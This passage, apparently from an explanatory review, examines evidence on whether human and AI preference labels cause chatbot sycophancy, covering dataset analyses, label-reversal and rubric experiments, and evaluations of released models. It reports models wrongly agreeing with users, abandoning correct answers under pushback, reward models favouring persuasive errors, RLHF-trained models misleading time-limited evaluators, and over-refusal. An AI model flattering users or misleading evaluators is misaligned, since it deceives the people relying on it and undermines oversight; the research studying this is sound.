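Agreement isn't always a fault, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, allowed for this by having an AI grader assess the user's claim as well as the answers. In checks against people's judgements, the grader matched them about 92% of the time. The researchers used it on three preference datasets:

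| | Anthropic, 2022 | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference between more and less agreeable | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| The same difference when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

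The researchers conclude that the data don't support the claim that labellers generally like flattery. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. But in Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers, the preference was strongest in some of the cases where agreement was wrong. In those cases, Community Alignment's labellers slightly preferred answers that corrected the user. The datasets differ in their labellers, conversations and candidate answers, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the different results.

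People in the first two datasets chose the more agreeable of two answers about 59% of the time. Training can greatly enlarge even a modest preference like this, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the datasets, so they could not check whether this happened.

### From a labeller's bias to a chatbot's habit

Shapira and colleagues worked out when labellers' bias should make a chatbot more sycophantic. They consider cases where the user holds a false belief, and compare pairs of answers, one agreeing with the user and the other correcting them. For each pair, they take the log odds that a labeller prefers the agreeing answer. If the average across pairs is positive, a reward model that fits the preferences exactly will give agreeing answers higher scores on average. Mild training to increase those scores then makes the chatbot agree more often.

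The average log odds can be negative even when labellers usually prefer the agreeing answer, because a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% prefer it in the tenth, perhaps because it is obviously dangerous. The log odds are +0.41 for each of the nine pairs and −4.60 for the tenth, so the average is about −0.09 and the reward model scores correcting answers higher overall. If the dataset left out the rare dangerous case, the average would be +0.41 and agreeing answers would score higher.

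As with any majority preference, the effect also depends on how the chatbot behaved before training. If all agreeing answers score 0.05 higher than all corrections and β is 0.1, a chatbot that agreed with a false claim half the time would agree 62% of the time after training, while one that agreed 2% of the time would rise to only about 3%. Teaching a model the facts before this training therefore gives some protection.

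To test the link between scores and behaviour, the researchers added a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

They then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. This supports the last part of the argument, that biased scores produce biased behaviour. The link from labellers to scores remains a mathematical result, because the experiment used finished reward models and did not examine or change their labels.

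### How much sycophancy comes from other stages?

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. Labellers' preferences can't explain that initial sycophancy, because they hadn't been used yet. Some forms of sycophancy then increased during reinforcement learning.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, traced two kinds of sycophancy through 13 versions of open models, from pretraining to release. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and measured how far a user's claim shifted the probability of each option. Such claims already shifted the probabilities in pretrained models, and a professor's claim had more effect than an unreliable stranger's. In ten such comparisons on four datasets, the difference had the same direction in pretrained models and their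 released descendants in 196 of 200 cases.

When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" to a correct answer, pretrained models mostly kept it. Every post-trained version abandoned its correct answer more often than its pretrained counterpart did, even when the two were equally confident at first.

This is still weak evidence against preference labels in particular, because the change had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then made the OLMo-2 models more likely to give in and the Tülu-3 models less likely. In the main tests, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were scored only on the letter of the option they chose, so larger models that reason before they answer may behave differently.

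### What happens when researchers change the labels?

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, went further by reversing the labels. They worked with OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published training data. They asked each version 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to its answers in 11 ways, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model gave in about 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO.

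For about half of the DPO data, the developers generated one answer to each prompt with a large model, Qwen3-32B, and another with a small one, Qwen3-0.6B. They always labelled the large model's answer as better, without anyone comparing the two. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B on this part of the data alone, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%.

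The data contained no obvious sycophancy for the model to copy. Only 4% of the examples were conversations with more than one user message, and the researchers found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact. The chatbot did not wrongly give in to any of these corrections.

This seems to have happened because the large Qwen model itself gives in more often. In the same test, it gave in 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. DPO trains a model to reproduce whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, and here the consistent difference was which model had written them. The student apparently picked up the large model's general habits, including giving in, even though the data contained no flattery for a developer to find and remove. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate.

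This experiment is strong evidence that labels can cause sycophancy, but it provides little evidence about labellers, because the labels recorded which model wrote an answer, not anyone's opinion of it. Reversing the labels also changed much more than sycophancy, since it trained the student to prefer a far weaker model's answers.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed an AI judge's instructions instead. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one rubric that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. The researchers didn't mention sycophancy in the prompt for writing the rubrics, but the rubric that emphasised social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

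The researchers then trained a copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with each rubric, using the same prompts and method. Models trained with the rubrics that emphasised the values wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the opposite rubrics. Emphasising the value led to more wrong agreement for all 20 values, and the average gap grew from 0.3 percentage points after ten training steps to 3.0 after 1,000. When the researchers picked 20 values at random, emphasising the value increased wrong agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. A rubric that sounds kind can therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic, but there is no reason to think that most do.

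Developers can also reduce sycophancy without changing any preference labels. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), researchers further fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models on examples in which a claim's truth was independent of the user's opinion. The models then repeated users' opinions up to 10% less often. This improvement doesn't show that the original fine-tuning data caused the sycophancy.

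### How do people test later models for sycophancy?

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when user tests looked good. Outside researchers can run similar tests on released models, as DelusionEval did with real conversations.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a broader test from 3,298 invented messages and gave it to 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. When the models had no information about the user, they wrongly agreed with 0.18% to 47.88% of messages, depending on the model. On average, they agreed with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it.

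The researchers then put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message. Wrongful agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The researchers hadn't retrained the models, so labels can't explain the increase directly, although earlier training may have taught the models to agree more when given a user's profile. The users were synthetic, but the result makes memory a more plausible contributor to the GPT-4o failure.

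If a test only counts changed answers, a model that rarely changes any answer, right or wrong, can appear to have good judgement. Suppose a user's wrong claim reduces the lead of a model's correct answer over the wrong one by 2 points of log odds. A model that began with a lead of 1 will switch, while one that began with a lead of 3 won't, even though the claim moved both equally. Yao and colleagues found that post-training gives models much larger leads. This makes their answers harder to change, whether the user is misleading them or correcting a mistake.

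### Long answers and persuasive mistakes

People often blame labellers for chatbots' long answers full of headings and bullet points. Zhang and colleagues found that disputed answers often differ in length and format, but this doesn't show that labellers want longer ones. Labellers may also choose a longer answer because it contains something useful that the shorter one leaves out.

A fair test would change only one trait of an answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in reward models, used AI rewriting for this. To test for vagueness, the researchers asked a model to make an answer broad and shallow, and then to make it concrete at roughly the same length. If a reward model preferred the vague version, length could not be the reason. A similar test for length would add words but no information, and one for formatting would put the same sentences into a list.

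Even a clear bias among labellers wouldn't explain every long-winded chatbot, because developers can also give a chatbot bonuses for brevity during training, as NVIDIA did with Nemotron 3 Nano. A bonus set too low or too high could make the chatbot's answers longer or shorter than its labellers would like.

Persuasive mistakes are more serious, because labellers may reward them without knowing it. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that RLHF made models better at convincing evaluators who had only a few minutes to check an answer, but no better at the task. Their experiment compared models before and after RLHF, so it tested that whole stage of training rather than comparing one set of labels with another.

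Sharma and colleagues had studied the problem with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they sampled 4,096 answers from a model told to agree with the user, and used a reward model to choose the most convincing. Five crowdworkers then compared the chosen answer with one that corrected the user and explained why. The crowdworkers had no internet access and were not the users who held the misconception. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

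The reward model used to train Claude 2 had the same weakness. It scored the sycophantic answer higher than a correction without an explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic answer higher than a correction with an explanation 45% of the time.

The researchers also compared this reward model with an ideal judge that always preferred truthful answers. Each chose the best of the same 4,096 answers about the hardest misconceptions. The reward model's choice was sycophantic about 75% of the time, and the ideal judge's about 25%. Better judgement therefore prevented most of the sycophantic choices, but even the ideal judge could choose only from the answers available. Because the experiment selected among finished answers, it doesn't show how much training with better labels would improve a chatbot.

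### A standard for blaming the labels

The most convincing way to attribute a failure to labels is to change only the labels and see whether the failure changes. Researchers would train copies of the same model with the same prompts, candidate answers and method, but with labels that favour different answers. They would then measure the failure in the finished chatbots, preferably over several training runs for each set of labels, because results can differ even between runs with identical labels.

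A few failures have passed some version of this test:

| Failure | Change to the labels | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in when the user objects | Blank and colleagues reversed them | 35% with the original labels, 0.6% with the reversed ones | The labels followed which model wrote the answer, not human judgement |
| Agreeing with unfounded claims | Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed the AI judge's rubric | 39.9% with one set of rubrics, 36.9% with the opposite set | The researchers chose values likely to have an effect |
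| Toxic answers | Ali and colleagues used women's or men's ratings | Toxicity was 0.035 lower with women's ratings | The models were uncensored and every prompt concerned gender |

Only the toxicity experiment used labels from people. For sycophancy, the best experiments show that preference training can cause it, but the evidence about human labellers comes from analysing their choices, without retraining a chatbot on different ones. In a related test, Bianchi and colleagues made over-refusal worse by adding safety examples, but that changed which cases were in the data. Overconfidence about facts, excessive length and persuasive mistakes have not been clearly traced to the labels, because the experiments changed the whole training stage, adjusted the reward or did not train a chatbot.

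OpenAI could apply the standard to the GPT-4o update by retraining the model without users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A fall in sycophancy would show that the ratings were necessary for the failure, but not that they were its only cause. If the failure occurred only because several changes together weakened the main reward signal, removing any one of them might have prevented it. OpenAI would then need to train versions with different combinations of the changes, and it still couldn't assign each change an exact share of the blame.
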